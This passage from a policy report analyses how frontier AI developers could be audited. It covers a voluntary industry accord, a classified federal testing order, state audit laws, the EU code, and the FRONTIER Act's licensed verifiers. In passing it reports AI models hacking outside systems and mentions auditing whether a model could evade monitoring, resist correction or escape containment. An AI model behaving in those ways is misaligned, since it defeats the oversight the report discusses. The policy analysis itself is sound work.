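The December dates didn't change any of this. They set a deadline for hiring the auditor but, as Stan points out, not for finishing the audit. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, have the audit start the following summer and still meet the deadline. The findings go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers entitles the government or the public to see them.

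The Accord also has no test of who qualifies as an auditor. This is the main objection of Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She argues that without a definition of who may do the work, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. She warns that a firm could review controls it helped design, and that customers could mistake a favourable report for a general endorsement even though its narrow scope left out major risks. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' own work.

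Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so rules of the kind Desai proposes would probably bring it business and shut out some competitors. That is a reason to be careful about her remedy, particularly if "qualified" came to mean experienced in conventional assurance. She does accept that assurance firms and technical evaluators know different things, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Whatever her motives, the gap she describes is clear from the wording, because "auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to cover METR, Accenture or a small, new consultancy. Anthropic already works with METR and Accenture, so it could plausibly argue that it met the third commitment before it signed.

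The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a definition of a qualified auditor, in which case the companies would be setting the entry requirements for their own auditors.

### The administration's case for self-policing

The administration treats the lack of compulsion as a deliberate choice. The vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump compared the Accord to "a constitution" and spoke of "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

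There are reasonable arguments for a pact over a statute besides the companies' knowledge of their own systems. Companies can write a two-page pact in days and amend it when the technology changes, whereas a statute can take years to pass and longer to fix. Companies also have a commercial motive to be careful. As Huang put it, "Safety is how trust is earned." The pact has had some effect, since six fierce competitors accepted the same four commitments and, about nine weeks later, the same dates. Its text also leaves room to turn the measures into law if that eventually makes sense.

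Self-policing is least reliable when a company is in a hurry. Basu mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI had people doing something like the second layer's job, and their managers overruled them. An outside auditor and a board committee are supposed to make overruling such warnings harder, but an auditor may not resist much if the same managers hired it and can decline to hire it again. Amodei signed the Accord and told reporters it was only "a start".

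Self-policing seems adequate for quickly getting auditors into companies that already want them. It does much less about companies that would rather not be audited, and a duty to accept audits is meant for those companies.

### Executive Order 14409 and classified testing

The Accord covers private auditors. Testing by the government itself falls under a separate federal arrangement, also voluntary, that comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

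Under Section 3 of the order, officials develop a classified set of benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model has crossed it and counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for this decision while still developing the model. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

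The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Coverage depends entirely on cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at biology would apparently not be covered.

The order does not mention CAISI. The officials in charge are the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, and may coordinate with other agencies. CAISI could contribute through the consultation or the coordination, but the order gives it no decision to make. This is a problem for plans to put CAISI at the centre of an auditing network, because the administration could have given it the central role in model testing and chose the NSA instead.

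Section 3 authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance, so a developer can decline to take part without formal consequences. It might still hesitate to decline, because the export controls imposed on Fable 5 ten days after the order showed that officials had other ways to stop a model.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the voluntary design could leave gaps because major developers might decline, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that using federal systems to gather sensitive details about models could make those systems a target.

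### A framework that only some companies have seen

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others went to the White House the next day and agreed to the framework.

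Most of what outsiders know about the framework's content comes from press reports and unnamed sources. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined state-of-the-art abilities or national security risk. Companies are to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and a mix of officials, not a single agency, will review them. During the review, the models sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and the developer's own staff may have limited access.

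The limit on staff access could matter a good deal, because companies often use a new model internally for weeks before the public sees it, and the Hugging Face incident involved an unreleased model. It would be one of the few rules anywhere that apply to this period. But because the model must be nearly ready for launch when it arrives, much of the internal use would already have happened.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, so it would not cover the releases that worry Washington most, those from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. CAISI can still download and test such models, as it did with GLM-5.2, but only after their public release. Smaller developers worry instead that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

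Stan (2026) reported on 9 September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still secret a day later. The White House appears not to have released it since, but the only evidence for this is the lack of any report of a release.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers who knew the benchmark questions could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might use a published threshold to work out which models are worth stealing. But these reasons don't explain why a developer shouldn't know whether the framework applies to it, or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

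Critics object to the arrangement for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that the job belongs in a civilian agency. Thierer's label seems too strong for something a company can refuse, but a secret standard gives officials a lot of discretion, and the companies included have an advantage over those left out.

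The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) offers the most useful criticism for a network's designer. It points out that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and don't take money from the developers they would assess. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

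That would be a small network of vetted outsiders, and the government could probably build it without a new statute. But the proposal plays down a limit on the assessors' independence. They would be independent of OpenAI, but less clearly so of the agency whose decisions they were checking, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them and already has contracts with them.

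### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by imposing legal duties on frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ sharply on outside audits.

California's SB 53 of 2025 requires large AI developers to disclose how they use third-party evaluators, but it doesn't require them to accept an outside audit. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report the extent to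 which third-party evaluators were involved. A company that fails to publish these documents, or breaks its own framework, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, appears to follow California closely on this point after amendments in 2026. Illinois went further with SB 315. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the law requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year and sets rules on access, retention and publication for the results. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and helped word this one, so its account may be generous.

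| Clause | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required | Required | Required, with yearly updates |
| Disclose the use of outside evaluators | Required, in the framework and at release | Appears to follow California | Rules on publishing audit results |
| Have an outside audit | Not required | Apparently not required | Required every year |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, if it wants one | Apparently the developer |

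If Halden had never used an outside evaluator, it would be breaking the law in Illinois, but it could apparently comply in California by publishing a framework that gives third parties little or no role and then reporting at release that none took part.

The weaker duty still has some value. Customers and journalists can see that Halden used no auditor while its rivals used METR, and Halden may find the comparison embarrassing. The duty also costs little and avoids pushing companies into hasty audits when few firms can do good ones. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against prescribing particular tests, but it is less convincing against a general duty to accept an audit by a competent outsider, because the auditor can update the tests without a new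 law.

A bad audit may satisfy an audit duty as well as a good one. The Coalition reports that two California measures from 2026 deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has directed a legislative commission, through HB 797, to study licensing and recommend a bill.

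California is preparing to register auditors, but frontier developers don't have to hire them. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, who need no licence as far as the Coalition's account goes. A developer could meet its Illinois duty by hiring a firm from the California register, and together the two states would then be closer to having a network than either is alone. Nobody designed the two schemes to work together, though, and the FRONTIER Act would override some state law in this area.

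### The European rule on external evaluators

The European Union backs a voluntary code with a legal duty. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did that year, but they must then show that they meet the Act by other means.

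By default, signatories to the code's safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test a model. A signatory may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. A signatory may also skip it after searching early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failing to appoint any. In that case, the signatory has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

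This is narrower than the Accord in one respect, because it covers tests of the model and not a review of the company's controls. The developer still picks the evaluator. But refusing has quite different consequences, because the Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

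The second exception may matter most, because few organisations can test a frontier model well. A developer that searches in good faith and finds them all busy still complies with the code.

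## Deciding who licenses auditors and what the standards body keeps

If a law requires companies to accept audits, someone has to decide which auditors qualify. Under the most detailed American proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a new official in the Commerce Department would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess the largest developers. The bill gives CAISI no named role.

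Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day and had taken no further action by early September. It was still pending in October. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

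### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
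| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

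A company enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and so avoid the IVO. A company with no revenue would also avoid the annual audit.

Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. King objects that better algorithms may let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If training became twice as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take a quarter as many in two years, and the Act would no longer cover new models of the same ability. King would let Commerce move the threshold in either direction, and would also cover any model that scores high enough on designated benchmarks.

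### Checking compliance and checking adequacy

The audit of a large developer is about compliance. If Halden fell in this tier, Northgate would check whether Halden had followed its framework, including its promise about cyberattacks, describe any important departures and assess the company's internal controls. Northgate would need proven competence and no financial interest in Halden, but not a licence. Halden could pay Northgate as long as the fee did not depend on the findings.

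Northgate would not have to decide whether Halden's promise was strict enough. Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should rule out an empty one, but above that minimum Halden would still choose the standard it is audited against.

If Halden grew into the top tier, it would also need an IVO, which would judge whether the framework and everything related to it were good enough. The IVO's review would include models that Halden used only internally, and it would report at least every six months. Each report would go to Halden and the under secretary at the same time, so Halden could not negotiate the wording before the government saw it. Halden would have 14 days to respond with planned fixes, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether they were adequate. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report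 that within seven days.

Unusually, the bill deems a developer's safeguards acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable chance that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident involving weapons, crime without human oversight or loss of control.

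The bill contains no formula, but the natural reading is a comparison of expected values:

B > p × L

B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose Halden-4 is expected to bring $3 billion of benefits in a year, and the IVO puts the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $2 billion, so the model passes. If the IVO puts the chance at 2%, the expected loss is $4 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of two, so two competent IVOs could easily reach opposite verdicts.

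The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people at risk do not benefit. Commerce could write firmer requirements for assessments, and the value of an IVO's verdict would probably depend on whether it did.

### Granting and revoking a licence

To become an IVO, Northgate would send the under secretary a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that Northgate was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on licensing and revocation.

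The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if Northgate's plan proved misleading, if Northgate seriously departed from it or lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Northgate would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

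This defence gives an IVO a good reason to report bad news, but it may also encourage defensive auditing. An IVO that recommended 80 fixes would be better protected than one that recommended only the four that mattered, and Halden would find it harder to tell which to make first.

### Emergency orders

CAISI's tests currently have no formal connection to any decision to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found inadequate safeguards and an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

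A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue one before completing a technical assessment. Halden could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could mean prison.

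This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The export control directive against Fable 5 would have been unlawful if that risk had been its main justification. But an administration could get around the limit by giving a different reason, such as trade policy.

The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice, and could act without a referral from an IVO. Until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An official acting in bad faith could therefore keep a model offline for weeks, a long time in this industry. The power seems necessary for a real emergency, but it lets a political appointee make a technical judgement.

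### The override of state law

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive some reports and could sue developers for violations.

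A state could argue that the word "new" protects obligations already in force when the Act passed, but the sponsors' summary supports the opposite reading. California's proposed register of AI auditors might survive in part because it binds auditors, while the override concerns obligations on developers.

The override could prevent Illinois from enforcing its annual audit before the federal audit duties begin. The override would take effect on enactment, but the federal compliance audit would begin a year later. The duty to use an IVO would begin a year after the under secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client. Commerce would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules, so the largest developers might not need an IVO until 18 months or more after enactment. A simple amendment could keep state audit laws in force until the federal duties began.

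An earlier draft would have overridden much more. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged that draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping override. According to King, more than 200 state legislators also signed a letter against it. After the sponsors narrowed the override, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced.

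### How CAISI lost the licensing job

The earlier draft was the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released for comment in June 2026. The nearly 300-page package also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Under Section 112 of the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI's director would have licensed and overseen the IVOs, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that the IVOs would have checked the large developers twice a year and sent the results to CAISI. The draft would have funded CAISI at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its regular appropriation, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

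The FRONTIER Act gives most of these duties to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Act creates this position only through one line in its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would fill it without the Senate vote that the department's other under secretaries need. The Act also drops the earlier draft's $100 million and its authority to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Large developers would pay registration fees, but these would cover only the cost of running the register.

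The lack of a budget is a serious weakness, because the under secretary would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, build a secure system for reports and judge whether each applicant's methods could detect catastrophic risks. Without funding, the under secretary might grant licences slowly, which would delay the IVO duty, or carelessly, which would be worse. Congress could fund the office separately, but that would take another bill or an amendment.

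The bill still allows CAISI an informal role but doesn't require one. For instance, the under secretary could adopt CAISI's tests as minimum requirements. A finding that supports a final emergency order must also include a technical assessment that applies any relevant methods the Commerce Secretary has published, and CAISI is an obvious candidate to write those methods.

### Where IVOs came from

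The IVO is based on regulatory markets, an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed for AI in 2019 and developed in a 2023 paper. In ordinary regulation, the government writes detailed rules and sends its own inspectors. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, and each company must hire one. The private regulators compete to find better methods, and the government removes those whose clients don't achieve the outcome.

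Fathom, a nonprofit, took up the idea and backed California's SB 813. The original 2025 bill would have let private organisations certify developers with the state attorney general's approval. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits, giving companies a reason to volunteer. The FRONTIER Act instead compels the largest developers to take part and gives legal protection to the IVO. SB 813 has since become a more modest plan for working groups on standards.

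Hadfield and Clark's scheme works best when the government can observe the outcome. If private regulators oversaw food safety, officials could count poisonings and compare them within a year. Catastrophes are too rare for this. If nothing goes wrong in n years of observation, officials can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. To show that each developer's risk was below 1% a year, they would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take almost 38 years with eight developers.

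Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for "real-world outcomes", which is attractive in principle, but officials would have to judge an IVO mostly by substitutes such as smaller incidents, near misses and repeated tests. Doing so would take much more technical skill than counting disasters.

### Competition between verifiers

The case for several verifiers is still good. Methods for testing AI go out of date quickly, and a private body can replace a test without waiting for Congress or a federal rulemaking. King expects the market to attract former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government institutes. Competing IVOs would also make different mistakes, so one team's blind spot would be less likely to affect every developer. The bill also lets IVOs hire specialist subcontractors, which should help small groups that excel at one kind of test.

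But the developer chooses its IVO, and may not want the same things from it as the public does. King argues that no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. Those preferences give IVOs a reason to be fast, competent and inexpensive, but not to be strict. An IVO with those qualities could get plenty of business even if it rarely found anything wrong.

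An IVO loses its business if it loses its licence, so it has some reason to resist. Whether that reason is enough depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an honest, harsh report creates a 30% chance that Halden will take its $20 million contract elsewhere, for an expected cost of $6 million. If Northgate's licence is worth $60 million and a soft report creates a 5% chance of losing it, the soft report has an expected cost of only $3 million, so Northgate makes more money by being lenient. If the chance of losing the licence rises to 15%, the soft report's expected cost rises to $9 million, and Northgate makes more money by being honest.

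The figures are invented, and many auditors would be honest anyway. But competition seems likely to improve quality only if the licensing office can recognise bad work, and the FRONTIER Act gives that office no money. Lawsuits would add little pressure to do good work, because a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless the claimant proved wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This immunity may be necessary to attract any IVOs, since a single claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit.

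The bill's sponsors seem to have seen part of the problem, because the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. Pressure towards leniency might also ease if someone other than the developer chose the IVO, perhaps through a clearinghouse like the one the Federation of American Scientists has proposed.

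### Anthropic's draft without licences

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

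Under Anthropic's draft, registration would not test the quality of evaluators. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The same pressure exists under the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's draft removes the main check on it. This is an odd position for Clark's company, since his own proposal depends on the government licensing the private regulators.

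The draft would also make it harder to stop a model. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, escapes from containment and AI that automates AI research.

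After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a court involved. The same concern could justify caution about licensing, because a hostile official might revoke the licence of an auditor who gave an unpopular company a fair report. This concern supports allowing appeals and publishing the reasons for licensing decisions, but it doesn't justify letting any organisation declare itself qualified.

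Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the draft's language on overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In his statement, which appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he described the draft as a translation of the company's existing policy framework and said it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. That framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for a "qualified" independent evaluator, so requiring a licence or accreditation would arguably fit it better than the leaked text does.

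### OpenAI and the Senate proposals

OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act's approach. Its own framework, as summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would turn recent state laws into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". It includes Illinois's SB 315 among those laws, which suggests it could accept a federal audit duty.

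OpenAI's proposal and the FRONTIER Act differ mainly on CAISI's role. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI to be the government's leading evaluator of frontier models and to measure how far AI has begun to improve itself. The Act relies instead on private IVOs and a new under secretary. OpenAI may simply trust CAISI's experience, but it already works with CAISI under a voluntary agreement, and a licensed IVO with a legal right to see OpenAI's records would demand more of the company.

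Senator Maria Cantwell's proposals concern the standards body more than the auditors. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) reported in March that she was committed to a federal standard that would assure the public about AI's safety. She and three colleagues have also reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a basis in statute, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. The bill does not appear to set up a licensing scheme, but it could supply the testing body for an auditor network that someone else sets up.

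The House's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would also write CAISI's role into law, has advanced further than the FRONTIER Act. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The vote suggests members find it much easier to agree on strengthening CAISI than on who should license auditors.

Another Senate bill could pass before any of these. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said in September that a proposal from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators were still negotiating, so they had not settled how it would treat auditors.

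### Four jobs for a standards body

These proposals disagree about CAISI partly because "a role for CAISI" can mean four different jobs.

| Job | What the network gains if CAISI does it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | Auditors use common methods, and readers can compare their results | A blind spot in one test affects every audit |
| Accrediting auditors | People who understand the tests judge who can run them | CAISI has a reason to defend auditors it approved |
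| Running classified tests | Private auditors don't need weapons secrets | Outsiders can't repeat the work |
| Ruling on results | The decision-maker understands the evidence | Developers become more guarded with CAISI |

If CAISI only writes tests, Northgate shares a starting point with other auditors but still uses its own judgement. It might use CAISI's hacking tasks and add others where CAISI's seem weak. CAISI could also keep part of each test secret, as it already does with some of its existing tests.

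Accreditation would give CAISI power over auditors as well as methods. A firm that thought CAISI's biology test was poor might hesitate to say so while its application was pending. CAISI would also need staff who can inspect organisations, which takes different skills from writing hacking tasks.

Classified testing is the easiest job to justify keeping in government. An IVO could assess Halden's safeguards and governance, while federal specialists checked whether Halden-4's answers would help somebody build a weapon. The IVO would still need to know enough about the result to write a sensible report. It might be told only that the model had passed or failed, which Northgate would have to accept on trust. CAISI would also have to share this work with other agencies, including the NSA.

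Ruling on results would change CAISI's relationship with developers the most. Companies now give it models with safeguards off, and it can't punish them for what it finds. If the same staff could block a release, Halden's lawyers would probably want to approve every file before CAISI saw it. A legal right of access would partly solve this, but people usually volunteer less information to investigators than to colleagues.

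Suppose that CAISI does all four jobs. It writes a biology test, accredits Northgate to run it, runs the classified part itself and approves Halden-4. A month later, someone uses the model to make a pathogen more dangerous. The cause may be a bad test, a bad auditor, a mistake in the classified work or a careless approval, and CAISI is responsible for each. To punish Northgate, it might have to admit that it should never have accredited the firm. CAISI would find it easiest to conclude that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

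King would keep CAISI as a source of shared methods and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. This seems a better split than the one in the Great American AI Act, if the licensing office has its own experts. If it had to borrow them from CAISI, the two would be separate mostly in name. The LessWrong post fairly objects that a new office would take time to staff, while CAISI already exists. One compromise would be to start the licensing office with CAISI staff on loan and bar them from judging auditors on tests they had written.

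### What happened with cryptographic modules

NIST has run a network of private testing laboratories for about three decades through the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which it operates with Canada's cybersecurity agency. The laboratories test cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys, and the government validates the results. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use validated modules, so companies that want to sell modules to them need a certificate.

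The process separates several of the jobs. NIST publishes the security standard, currently FIPS 140-3. Another NIST programme accredits the laboratories. A vendor chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and sends its report to the CMVP. Government reviewers read the report, question the laboratory and issue the certificate. A laboratory may not test a module it helped design.

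In an early NIST survey of 164 modules, laboratories found security flaws in nearly half. Vendors had paid for these tests, which shows that client-paid testers can find faults when they work to a detailed standard and a government reviewer reads their reports.

The review also became a bottleneck. In the first half of the 2020s, vendors commonly waited more than a year for a certificate after their laboratory finished its work. Accrediting more laboratories could not fix this, because all their reports went to the same small group of government reviewers. If 300 reports are waiting and reviewers finish 20 a month, a new report waits about 15 months, and faster laboratories only make the queue longer. NIST responded by issuing some interim certificates after a lighter review and working to automate parts of the process.

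Delays in validation can make security worse. A certificate covers a particular version of a module, so a vendor that fixes a newly discovered flaw may have to get the repaired version validated. Until then, an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. AI developers would face this problem much more often, since they change models and safeguards more frequently, and a 15-month wait would be longer than many models stay in use.

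The programme also shows what can go wrong when the same institution writes the standard and certifies products against it. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had helped design. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after the Snowden leaks had increased suspicion of a backdoor. Until then, a laboratory could correctly report that a module followed the standard, and the CMVP could correctly validate it, even though the standard was flawed. Outsiders were able to find the weakness because NIST had published the method. CAISI's secret tests would not get that scrutiny unless someone independent were allowed to examine them.

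AI auditing is also harder than cryptographic testing. A cryptographic laboratory can check a module against a long list of stable requirements, while an IVO would have to judge whether a company's whole approach to catastrophic risk was adequate. Government reviewers would find that judgement harder to verify from a written report, so each review might take longer.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the CMVP's queue by not requiring government approval of each report. If eight developers were in the top tier, IVOs would submit at least 16 regular reports a year, and each developer would have to respond within 14 days whether or not anyone in Commerce had read them. The under secretary could order extra assessments to check particular findings. Not requiring approval is probably the right choice for a field that moves so fast, but a bad report could stand for months before an official noticed.

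## Checking auditors before they are admitted

The FRONTIER Act would not require an official to approve each report, so it would matter a great deal who could write one. No US body yet admits auditors of frontier AI, but the government does vet cryptography laboratories and cloud security assessors, and much of that vetting would also work for AI auditors.

### Six steps to admission

Suppose Northgate applies to audit frontier developers. An authority that borrowed from existing programmes could take it through six steps: scope, staff, methods, security, a practical test and a limited admission.

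The scope comes first because an auditor who is good at one subject may be useless at another.

| Area | What the auditor has to judge | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | How far the model can carry out or assist attacks | People who have written working attacks themselves |
| Biology | Whether its answers would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous | Laboratory scientists, some with security clearances |
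| Loss of control | Whether the model could evade monitoring or resist correction | Researchers who test AI agents and the systems that watch them |
| Security of model weights | Whether a thief or an insider could copy the model | Penetration testers and data-centre specialists |
| Governance | Whether the company follows its own rules, and who can overrule a warning | Investigators who can interview staff and trace decisions |

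Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors examine social harms, such as addiction to AI. A network built around catastrophic risk would probably leave those to someone else. They suggest that organisations lacking some of the skills needed subcontract or join a consortium. Northgate could apply for cyber alone and team up with a university group that knows biology, provided the authority vets both and knows which of them signs the report.

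Next, the authority checks Northgate's staff. CVs are weak evidence in a field this young, so examiners should question the people who will do the work, each about their own job. UK government research with the Alan Turing Institute found that governance auditors need more leadership and strategy skills, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. It also found that firms mostly train their auditors in-house because little of the available training is practical. A course certificate therefore shouldn't count for much yet.

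The third step is to inspect methods and records. An examiner could pick one conclusion from an old Northgate report and ask to see everything behind it, including the exact model version, the prompts, the number of attempts and who checked the analysis. If Northgate can't reconstruct its own result after six months, nobody else will be able to. A firm with no past reports could do a trial audit instead.

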